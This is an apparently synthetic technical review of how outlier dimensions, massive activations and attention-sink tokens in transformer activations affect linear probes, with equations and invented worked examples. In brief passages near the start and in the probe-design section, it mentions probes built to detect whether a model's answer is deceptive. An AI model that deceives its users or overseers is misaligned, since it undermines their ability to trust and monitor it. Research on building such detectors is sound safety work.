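# Activation normalization, outlier dimensions and attention-sink tokens in probe design

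## Activation vectors, linear probes and three kinds of extreme value

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they hold. A linguist might use one to test whether a language model's activations encode the tense of a verb, and a safety researcher might test whether they encode that the model's answer is deceptive. In transformers, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, a few activation values are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These values can dominate a probe's training, and they distort averages and similarity scores. Activation normalization is the general term for rescaling activations before analyzing them, partly to control the extreme values.

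*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports extreme values in every trained transformer examined so far, although it also cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers, which Park and colleagues trained in 2025 using an optimizer chosen to avoid them. Most newer designs still produce extreme values. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found them in 12 public models of up to 397 billion parameters that replace many attention layers with recurrent layers, which need less computation.

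### How a transformer builds an activation vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of $d$ numbers for each one. This list is the token's activation vector, or hidden state, and each place in the list is a dimension. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, $d$ is 4,096. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. No block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

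$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector that enters block $i$ and $F_i$ is the block's computation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives this form for the Llama family, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. The vector at any depth is the original token vector plus the output of every block so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and probes are usually applied to it. Because it is a sum, a large value that one block adds stays there until a later block subtracts it.

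RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization, rescales the vector on its way into each block. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper substitute for the older layer normalization. It divides every entry by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies the result by a learned factor $g_j$, the gain, with one gain per dimension:

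$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}} = g_j\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_j}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Doubling every entry of $h$ also doubles the length, so the output stays the same. Before the gain is applied, no entry of the output can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for Llama 2 7B.

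Because of that ceiling, the values the model works with differ from those a probe usually receives. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 2,622 in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. A probe on the raw residual stream receives such values unchanged. The next block receives them after RMSNorm, which, leaving the gain aside, reduces the 2,622 to at most 64 and an entry of 0.2 in the same vector to less than 0.005.

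Discarding an activation vector's length seems to hurt a probe's performance only slightly. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes on raw vectors, on the same vectors scaled to length one, and on the length alone. They used seven language models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The probes trained on unit-length vectors performed nearly as well as those trained on raw vectors, and the probes trained on length alone did barely better than chance.

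RMSNorm divides each entry by the root mean square of its own vector, without using that dimension's values at other tokens. A dimension that is large at every token therefore stays large relative to the other dimensions, unless the learned gain shrinks it.

### What a linear probe minimizes

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio introduced the method on image classifiers. At each layer they trained a classifier $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$ on the activations $h$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a list of offsets, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. They blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back into the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, the probes' error rate fell almost continuously from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near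 the output.

For a yes-or-no label a single weight vector $w$ is enough, and the sign of the score $w^\top x$ (plus an offset) gives the prediction. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, write the usual training loss for $n$ examples as

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w^\top x_i}\right) + \tau\lVert w\rVert^2$$

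where $x_i$ is an activation vector and $y_i$ is its label, $+1$ or $-1$. The first term is the logistic loss, which is small when the score has the right sign and a good size. The second is the L2 penalty: the sum of the squared weights, times a strength $\tau$ that the researcher sets. The offset stays outside it. With thousands of dimensions and perhaps a few hundred examples, many weight vectors separate the two classes perfectly, and the logistic loss on its own would go on falling as the weights grew without limit. The penalty stops that growth and settles which of the many solutions the probe ends up with.

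The L2 penalty also makes the probe sensitive to the scale of each dimension. If the values of a predictive dimension were ten times larger, a weight one tenth the size would give the same scores and incur one hundredth of the penalty. The loss therefore favours dimensions that vary on a large scale, even if other dimensions predict the label better. Scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a standard Python tool for training such probes, applies an L2 penalty by default.

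Recent probes are built in much the same way. The deception detectors in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) are logistic regressions with an L2 penalty. Their input is the residual stream at layer 20, averaged over all tokens of the model's response except the last five, with each dimension standardized to mean zero and variance one. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for word identity and grammatical form. They used the same penalty with a squared-error loss, which has an exact solution and needs no iterative training.

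Some statistical vocabulary is unavoidable from here on. The mean of a dimension is the average of its values over all the vectors in a dataset. Its variance is the average squared distance of those values from the mean. The covariance matrix is a $d$-by-$d$ grid with the variances on its diagonal and, in every other place, a number for how strongly two dimensions rise and fall together. An eigenvalue of that matrix is the variance of the data along one of its principal directions, which are perpendicular to one another and uncorrelated. For vectors with mean zero the matrix is

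$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top$$

Eigenvalues give a quick check for extreme values. Li and Subramani counted the principal directions needed to cover 90% of the variance at a middle layer. The count was 2,051 of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, 794 of 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B, and one for GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. A count of one shows that the data contain extreme values, but these could come from a dimension that varies widely at every token or from a few tokens with enormous values.

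### Columns, rows and cells

A text's activations form a table with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. An outlier dimension is a column, a sink token is a row, and a massive activation is a single cell.

A column stands out when its mean or variance is unusual across most tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports a dimension with a mean of 180 in the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 language model. The other 767 dimensions averaged −0.084, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.77. The paper calls such a column a "rogue dimension".

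For each token, an attention block computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and these weights add up to one. A sink token is a token that receives a large share of the weight regardless of its meaning. It is usually the first token in the text, where many models place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token.

Sun, Chen and colleagues loosely define an extreme cell as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. In a short sentence fed to Llama 2 7B, they found at most four such values among roughly 40,000. They were all in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. A cell that large makes its token's vector far longer than the others, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes the effect on the table as a dominant singular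 value, meaning that one direction accounts for most of the table's total size.

Massive activations mostly sit in the rows of sink tokens, but the evidence is against treating all three kinds of extreme value as one phenomenon. Sun, Chen and colleagues also searched Llama 2 7B and 13B for outlier dimensions, using an earlier threshold test, and found 10 and 25, none of which held massive activations. Massive activations can also shrink without sinks becoming less common. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an element-wise function in place of RMSNorm, the largest activation dropped from 3,818 to 153, but their measure of how common sinks are rose from 46% to 61%.

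An outlier dimension needs a correction across tokens, such as subtracting the dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For a sink token, it is simplest to leave the token out. The deception detectors leave out the first token of the prompt because they average over the response only. This also removes any massive activation at that token. If the token has to stay, its extreme values can be clipped. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) clips the five dimensions with the highest variance to within three standard deviations. Before clipping, the largest single dimension held about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models.

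Mixing up the cases can also lead a researcher to correct data that don't need correcting. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that dimension 788 of Llama 3.1 held 32% of the variance in the residual stream, which raised the concern that it had distorted every measurement on that model. But the measurements that mattered came from a single control token just before the model's decision, and the extreme values were at other tokens. At the control token, the variance was spread over the equivalent of about ten dimensions, even in raw vectors, where a dominant outlier would have pushed the number towards one.

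### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, with three tokens and three dimensions in place of thousands.

| Token | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 39 | 2,000 |
| cat | 2 | 40 | −1 |
| slept | −2 | 41 | 1 |

Dimension 2 is an outlier dimension, with values near 40 at every token. The value 2,000 is a massive activation because it just reaches the threshold of 1,000 times the median magnitude, which is 2 in this table.

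The average of the three rows is (0.33, 40, 666.67). Its second entry comes from the extreme column and its third almost entirely from the extreme cell, although no token has a value anywhere near 667. To see which tokens the average resembles, researchers commonly use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The average points in almost the same direction as the vector for "The", with a cosine similarity of 0.999. Its similarity is 0.03 with "cat" and 0.08 with "slept".

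For "cat" and "slept", the numerator is −4 + 1,640 − 1 = 1,635 and the lengths are 40.06 and 41.06, so the similarity is 0.994. This is high only because of dimension 2. Without it, the vectors are (2, −1) and (−2, 1), which are exact opposites with a similarity of −1. The 2,000 instead lowers the similarity between "The" and "cat", which is −0.005 but would be 0.997 if an ordinary 2 replaced the 2,000. RMSNorm without its gain would not change any of these similarities, because cosine similarity already divides by length.

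Variance is misleading here. Dimension 3 holds more than 99.999% of the total variance because of one cell, while dimension 2, the true outlier column, has the lowest variance of the three. Subtracting each column's mean does not help while the first row is in the data. It removes the offset of 40 from dimension 2, but it also subtracts 666.67 from every value in dimension 3, so "cat" becomes (1.67, 0, −667.67) and "slept" becomes (−2.33, 1, −665.67). This raises their similarity to above 0.9999. Without the first row, the column means are 0, 40.5 and 0, and subtracting them removes the offset without creating a new one.

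## Outlier dimensions: how they are found, where they come from and what they encode

Researchers agree that a few activation dimensions stand out, but some identify them from the model's weights, some from the size of the activations and some from their variance. Anyone who plans to correct or remove outlier dimensions before training a probe has to choose one of these criteria, and the choice can change which dimensions count as outliers in the same data.

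### Detection rules

The early work mostly concerned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of it. Each layer of these models ends with layer normalization, which computes

$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of one vector, and the model learns a scaling factor $\gamma_j$ and a bias $\beta_j$ for each dimension. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) counts a dimension as an outlier if its scaling factor and its bias both lie at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, 308 and 381, met this test. For RoBERTa, the paper lowers the cut-off to two standard deviations. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti,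 Rogers and colleagues, 2022) also requires that disabling the dimension reduce accuracy on a benchmark task by at least five times the usual amount.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, looked at activations instead. They wanted to run models with 8-bit numbers, but extreme values reduced the precision of all the others. They count a dimension as an outlier if it has values with a magnitude of 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose these thresholds for practical reasons. Handling values of 6 or more separately was enough to stop the compression from hurting the model, and the two percentages leave exactly one outlier in the smallest model studied (125 million parameters). They measured the values at the inputs to the attention projections and the first feed-forward layer, so 6 may not be a suitable cut-off for a raw residual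 stream.

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, counted a dimension as an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average over all dimensions. They credit this definition to Kovaleva and Puccetti, but neither paper uses it, and Puccetti's factor of five refers to damage, not variance. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, ranked the absolute values of all activations in a layer across 50,000 text samples and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value fell within the top 1%.

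An invented layer with 100 dimensions and 1,000 tokens shows how far these rules can diverge. In this example the same pattern repeats at every layer, so the 25% condition rules nothing out.

| Dimension | Values | Variance | Variance rule (Rudman) | Magnitude rule (Dettmers) | Median rule (Macocco) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | half 39, half 41 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| B | half −4, half 4 | 16 | yes | no | no |
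| C | half −10, half 10 | 100 | yes | yes | no |
| 97 others | half −1, half 1 | 1 | no | no | no |

The average variance is 2.14, which puts the variance cut-off at 10.7. Dimension A falls below the cut-off because its values are large but hardly change. A's values make up the entire top 1% of this table (1,000 values), so the median rule cannot select C.

If one cell of an ordinary column is replaced with a massive activation of 2,000, the variance of that column rises to about 4,000 and the cut-off to about 210. The variance rule then flags only this column and no longer flags B or C. The results of the other two rules do not change, so leaving out sink tokens matters most for the variance rule.

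Variance is more relevant for a probe with an L2 penalty, because the probe's offset can absorb the constant 40 in dimension A. The constant also matters for averages and similarity scores.

The rules sometimes agree on real models. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the dimensions that hold the largest or smallest entry of most vectors. In RoBERTa-base they found dimensions 588 and 77, the same pair that the weight-based rule finds. In BERT-base they found 557, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues found 308 and 381. The two groups may have used different releases of the model, since Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that the Google and Hugging Face copies of BERT-base have outliers in different dimensions. The layer also matters. Most of the last-layer outliers that Macocco and colleagues found were not outliers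 in earlier layers, so a list of outlier dimensions from one layer is a poor guide to another.

### Four proposed causes

An early hypothesis was that outlier dimensions come from the scaling factors and biases of layer normalization. Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing the weights at positions 308 and 381 in the output normalization of every BERT layer raised the model's loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, while doing the same in the input embeddings or linear layers changed little. Zeroing an equal number of the largest scaling factors, regardless of position, raised the loss only to 2.74, so the damage depended on zeroing the same position across layers. These tests show where BERT produces the large values, but the paper doesn't explain why training puts them there.

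Later experiments showed that transformers produce outliers even without a separate scaling factor for each dimension. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a 200-million-parameter model that used a single normalization scale for all dimensions. Its activations were, if anything, more extreme. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, made the same change in a small GPT-2-style model, and the largest activation fell from 629 to 432, which is still large.

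Luo and colleagues attributed outlier dimensions to positional embeddings, the vectors that BERT and RoBERTa add to each token to mark its place in the text. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 is the largest entry in 99.8% of these vectors from the fourth position onward. A linear probe that predicted a token's position also relied more on the outlier dimensions than on the average dimension. They then trained two copies of RoBERTa-base from scratch, one with positional embeddings and one without, and only the first developed outliers. But the second predicted text very poorly, with a perplexity of 354 against 4.3 for the first (lower is better). It had no information about word order, so it may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little.

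GPT-style models allow a fairer test because each token can attend only to earlier ones, which lets the model learn something about order without positional encoding. Kaul and colleagues trained one this way. Its perplexity was 27.4, close to the ordinary version's 26.9, and its outliers were just as strong. Most current models use rotary encodings, which act inside attention and add nothing to the residual stream, and these models have outliers too. Positional embeddings may well have determined which dimensions stood out in RoBERTa, but transformers don't need them to form outliers.

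Token frequency has better support. Puccetti and colleagues found that the magnitudes in BERT's dimensions 308 and 381 correlate with how often a token appeared in the training data, far more than magnitudes in random dimensions do. They then trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on altered data:

| Training data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier |
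|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separator tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Many common tokens replaced by random rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The accuracies are for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Flattening the frequencies nearly removed the models' dependence on outliers. It also made the text partly nonsensical and the models worse, which the paper acknowledges could account for some of the effect. The same authors found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model with only 30 to 40 distinct tokens, as their account predicts. They did find outliers in an image model, which has no word frequencies to learn.

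Outlier dimensions are also linked to word frequency in newer models, but in a different way. Macocco and colleagues studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo 2. In five of them, the outlier dimensions push the model towards predicting common words such as "the" and "in", and setting these dimensions to zero made the predictions more varied. In BERT, Puccetti and colleagues found that removing outlier dimensions made the model predict common words more often. The two results need not conflict, because the models and the detection rules both differ. Training checkpoints of Pythia-12B suggest that the tendency to predict common words develops before most of the outlier dimensions. After 500 training steps, the model already overused common words but had only one outlier dimension. A substantial number appeared only around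 step 3,000 or 4,000.

A fourth possible cause is the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic asked why large values concentrate in a few dimensions of the residual stream when the model's design doesn't favour any individual dimension. Every block reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match and get a model with the same outputs. A feature should therefore be spread out, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each dimension.

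They measured the pile-up with kurtosis, which for the entries $x_j$ of one vector is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

It is about 3 for normally distributed entries and much higher when a few entries are extreme. Their model's kurtosis was far above 3. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These performed as well as the original, but the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. Rotating an already trained model barely changed its loss either, which counts against rounding errors as the cause. That left Adam, the optimizer behind most transformers, as the strongest remaining candidate. Adam changes each weight $\theta_j$ by

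$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta\,\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}+\epsilon}$$

where $m_j$ and $v_j$ are running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Every weight has its own divisor, so the result depends on the choice of coordinates. The forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a thought experiment that brings this out: rotate a network's parameters, train it and undo the rotation. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, and Adam gives a different one.

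Kaul and colleagues tested the optimizer's effect directly in GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which also scales updates using a running average of squared gradients. With plain gradient descent it was 5 or less, although those models needed eight times as much training. Kaul and colleagues also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule and rotates the resulting update back. OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis to 3.0 with almost the same perplexity as Adam (26.8 against 26.6). The outlier-free model that Park and colleagues trained in 2025 with a different optimizer also fits this explanation.

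The same paper's results show that Adam isn't the only cause. Restoring a separate gain for each dimension in an OrthoAdam model raised its kurtosis from 3 to 381. OrthoAdam's effect also depended on the architecture. At tokens after the first, OrthoAdam alone cut average kurtosis from 142 to 20 in a GPT-2-style model but left it at 170 in a Llama 2-style model of the same size. Kurtosis in the Llama 2-style model fell to 7 only when the attention weights could also sum to less than one. The paper treats outlier dimensions and attention to the first token as unrelated problems, which is hard to accept without qualification given the Llama 2 result.

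### Outliers in current models

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found outlier dimensions, which have large values at most tokens, in all four recent models they examined: Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS has neither massive activations nor attention sinks on real tokens, because its designers gave attention a learned substitute for the sink, but it still has outlier dimensions. In Qwen3-235B, dimension 1423 is large at most tokens and also holds a massive activation at the first token. An outlier dimension can therefore also hold a massive activation, which was not the case in Llama 2.

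The paper proposes that the large values serve to rescale the rest of the vector. Suppose the ordinary entries of a vector have a combined length $r$ and one outlier entry has the value $a$. RMSNorm divides everything by a quantity that includes $a$. If the gain for the outlier column is close to zero and the other gains are 1, the length of the output is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+a^2}}$$

With $r = 10$, raising $a$ from 0 to 30 shrinks the ordinary entries to about a third of their size, and the outlier almost disappears from the output. Trained models have such gains. Qiu and colleagues give an example of an outlier column with a gain of 0.006, where the average is about 1.

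They tested the idea on models with 2 billion parameters. Capping activations at 100 made training collapse, and capping them at 1,000 slightly raised the final loss. Adding a small learned gate after each RMSNorm, which gave the model another way to rescale, worked better. In a model that already had gated attention, it cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss. Outliers thus seem to provide rescaling that other components could also provide.

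Rescaling and Adam can both be part of the explanation. A large component along any direction in the residual stream can rescale the rest of the vector, whether that direction lies along one coordinate or is spread across thousands. Adam would explain why the direction tends to line up with one coordinate. A low kurtosis therefore rules out a dominant coordinate, but not a dominant direction spread over many coordinates. A probe with an L2 penalty on raw activations would be as sensitive to such a direction as to a single dominant coordinate, because rotating the data changes neither the scores the probe can produce nor the size of the penalty.

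### Noise or information

Experiments that delete outlier dimensions inside a model suggest that they contribute substantially to its behaviour, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel argued in 2021 that they dominate cosine similarity but contribute little to behaviour. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on each of nine language-understanding tasks from GLUE, then zeroed its two outlier dimensions in every layer. Scores fell by 44.1 points on sentence similarity, 32.3 on judging grammaticality and 20.8 on movie-review sentiment. Removing two random dimensions changed no score by much more than a point. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment over five training runs, and accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. In larger GPT-type models, Dettmers and colleagues found that zeroing at most seven outlier dimensions raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random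 ones raised it by about 0.1%.

These results show that later layers rely on the outliers, but not that the outlier columns hold information about the labels. If the large values rescale the rest of the vector, deleting them gives every later block inputs of the wrong size, whatever the columns encode. Two other results from *BERT Busters* support this reading. Zeroing the outliers only in the last layer, which supplies the input for the classifier, did not disrupt BERT. And when the researchers removed the outliers before fine-tuning, the model lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

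A probe's designer leaves the model intact and decides only whether to delete an outlier dimension from the vectors it produces. Luo and colleagues tested this on BERT and RoBERTa without fine-tuning. They averaged each sentence's token vectors, trained linear classifiers on three sentiment datasets and compared the results with and without the outliers. At the best layer, removing the outliers lowered BERT's score by at most 0.5 points and raised RoBERTa's by 0.1 to 0.3. In these two models, the other dimensions held whatever sentiment information the outliers did.

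That may not hold for every label. In the last layer of Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to the scores of common words as the other 5,084 dimensions together. Zeroing the outliers in the last layer cut next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, and in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 49.9% to 32.2%. Disrupted computation in later layers can't explain the loss, because there are none. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the same operation reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Macocco and colleagues found that the outliers' contribution to the scores of common words hardly depends on context. The outliers favour "the" even when the other dimensions outweigh them and the model predicts "States". A probe with its own offset gains nothing from a constant contribution, but the outlier values also correlate with the frequency of the predicted word, so a probe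 for anything related to frequency could use them.

The strongest evidence that outliers can hold label information comes from Rudman and colleagues. They fine-tuned eight models on five binary GLUE tasks (sentiment, two types of textual inference and two types of paraphrase detection), with four random seeds each. For each model, they took the last-layer sentence vectors and kept only the dimension with the highest variance. They computed its mean $\mu_\rho$ from 500 training sentences and classified each sentence by whether its value $x_\rho$ was above or below $\mu_\rho + \epsilon$. They tried every $\epsilon$ from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, with both directions of the inequality, and kept the combination with the best training accuracy. They later ran the same search on every other dimension. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks.

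| Model | Full model | Highest-variance dimension | Average relative loss | Best single dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 2.85% | 79.9% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 6.12% | 83.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 7.48% | 76.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 11.44% | 81.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 12.58% | 67.6% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 16.33% | 82.2% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 19.12% | 76.6% |
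| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 19.23% | 87.7% |

In GPT-2, one dimension out of 768 classified nearly as well as the full vector. In BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the highest-variance dimension did much worse, although another single dimension often came close to the full model. Across most models and tasks, dimensions with higher variance also classified better. The relative losses look smaller than they are because guessing already scores about 50% on most of these tasks and 68% on one of them. On sentiment, for example, DistilBERT's highest-variance dimension reached 54.4%, only slightly better than guessing. The scores in the last column are probably slightly too high, since each is the best of several hundred dimensions.

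Fine-tuning makes these results hard to carry over to probes, because it trains the model to separate the two classes in the same vectors that the experiment examines. If a dimension takes values around $+m$ for one class and $-m$ for the other, and the classes are equally common, that separation alone adds $m^2$ to its variance. High variance and good classification would then go together because training had produced both. In BERT, fine-tuning raised the average variance of the top dimension from 0.10 to 4.87, and the number of dimensions that met the outlier rule in at least one run from 2 to 62. GPT-2 already had six outliers before fine-tuning, and the same three remained the largest afterward, so training seems to have written the label into existing outliers. The experiment has no comparison with the untuned models, so it can't show whether those dimensions held any information about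 the label beforehand. The results are also limited to models with at most 410 million parameters and to tasks with two classes.

Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to delete outlier columns by default, above all when the probe reads a fine-tuned model. Replacing a column with zeros gives every example the same value, and no choice of weights can recover what distinguished them. Rescaling is reversible. If $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are a column's mean and standard deviation over the dataset, then

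$$w_j x_j = (w_j\sigma_j)\,\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j} + w_j\mu_j$$

A probe on the rescaled column can produce the same scores by using the weight $w_j\sigma_j$ and adding $w_j\mu_j$ to its offset. Rescaling changes only the L2 penalty, and therefore the advantage that the column had from its size alone. To test whether a column is pure noise, a researcher can train the probe on rescaled data with and without it and compare held-out accuracy. The difference would have been at most half a point in Luo's sentiment experiments, but in a fine-tuned GPT-2 the deleted column could have been one that classified almost as well as the whole vector.

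## How the first token acquires massive activations and becomes an attention sink

The massive activations at the first token hardly vary, unlike an outlier dimension, which can encode a label because its values differ between tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on 100 long texts and found that the two largest values by magnitude in a middle layer averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Since these values barely depend on the text, the model must produce them from something else, and researchers have now traced most of the steps.

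### Attention at the first position

An attention head gets its weights by comparing one token's query vector with the key vectors of the tokens it can see, and it uses them to average those tokens' value vectors. A causal mask hides later tokens, so the first token can see only itself. Its weight on itself is always 1, whatever the query and key are. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that the whole attention block then reduces to one fixed matrix:

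$$F_{\mathrm{attn}}(\tilde h_1) = W_{VO}^\top\,\tilde h_1, \qquad W_{VO} = \sum_i W_V^{(i)} W_O^{(i)}$$

Here $\tilde h_1$ is the first token's vector after RMSNorm, $W_V^{(i)}$ produces the value vectors of head $i$, and $W_O^{(i)}$ maps them back to the residual stream. The matrix is the same for every prompt, so training can shape it to push any first token in a particular direction.

At later positions, attention averages over several tokens, and averaging makes vectors shorter. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, work this out for value vectors of length one that all have cosine similarity $\alpha$ with a common direction and are otherwise random. If the attention weights are $p_i$, the expected squared length of the output $c$ is

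$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token, the sum and the length are both 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and equal weights on ten tokens, the sum is 0.1 and the length drops to 0.57. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the 65th.

Length can't be the only signal, though, because in Llama 3.2 1B the first token's output has a length of 1.04 and the second token's 1.03, yet only the first becomes a sink. Direction probably matters more. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the first attention layer of Llama 2, a single neuron in the next feed-forward block perfectly separates first tokens from all others. Peng and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which Li and others stopped a token in the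 middle of a text from attending to anything before it, and that token became a sink too.

Long runs of one repeated word have a similar effect. If nearly every visible token is "the", the average of their value vectors is almost the value vector of a single "the", which is what attention would output if the word came first. Yona and colleagues prove that the two cases become indistinguishable as the run grows. In Llama 2, they found that repeated words acquire vectors with norms as large as the BOS token's and attract similar attention. A sequence with long runs of the same token can therefore add many sink rows to a probing dataset, not just one.

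### How a feed-forward block produces the spike

The feed-forward block in Llama-style models computes

$$F_{\mathrm{ffn}}(\tilde h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\tilde h)\odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\tilde h)\big)$$

The gated feed-forward block multiplies its input $\tilde h$ by $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and by $W_{\mathrm{up}}$, applies the function SiLU to the first result, and multiplies the two entry by entry ($\odot$). SiLU returns nearly its input for large positive numbers and nearly zero for large negative ones. If a neuron's rows in $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ are the same vector $w$, and $w^\top\tilde h$ is large and positive, the neuron's output is about $(w^\top\tilde h)^2$. Doubling the projection on $w$ then roughly quadruples the output.

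Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this arrangement in Llama 2 7B. For a dimension $k$ that holds massive activations, the output of the block is roughly

$$F_{\mathrm{ffn}}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2(s,\tilde h)$$

where $s$ is a direction of length one and $\lambda_k$ is an unusually large factor. A vector pointing in a random direction has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with $s$, so it produces only about $\lambda_k$. A vector aligned with $s$ produces $4{,}096\,\lambda_k$ in this model. The fixed attention matrix pushes the first token's vector towards $s$, whereas most other tokens have almost no component in that direction.

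All the affected dimensions share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in a fixed ratio. The four largest values in one Llama 2 7B hidden state are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first two have a ratio of 1.69 and the last two a ratio of 1.68, as one would expect if each pair came from the same two dimensions at a different token.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) revise some of this in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They checked six models and found that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged only in Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the cosine similarity between the values before and after SiLU was 0.23. They propose that one entry of the block's input triggers the spike. In Llama 3.2 1B it is entry 894. In their example, this entry was 8.8 at the first token, where every other entry was below 2 in magnitude, and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other tokens.

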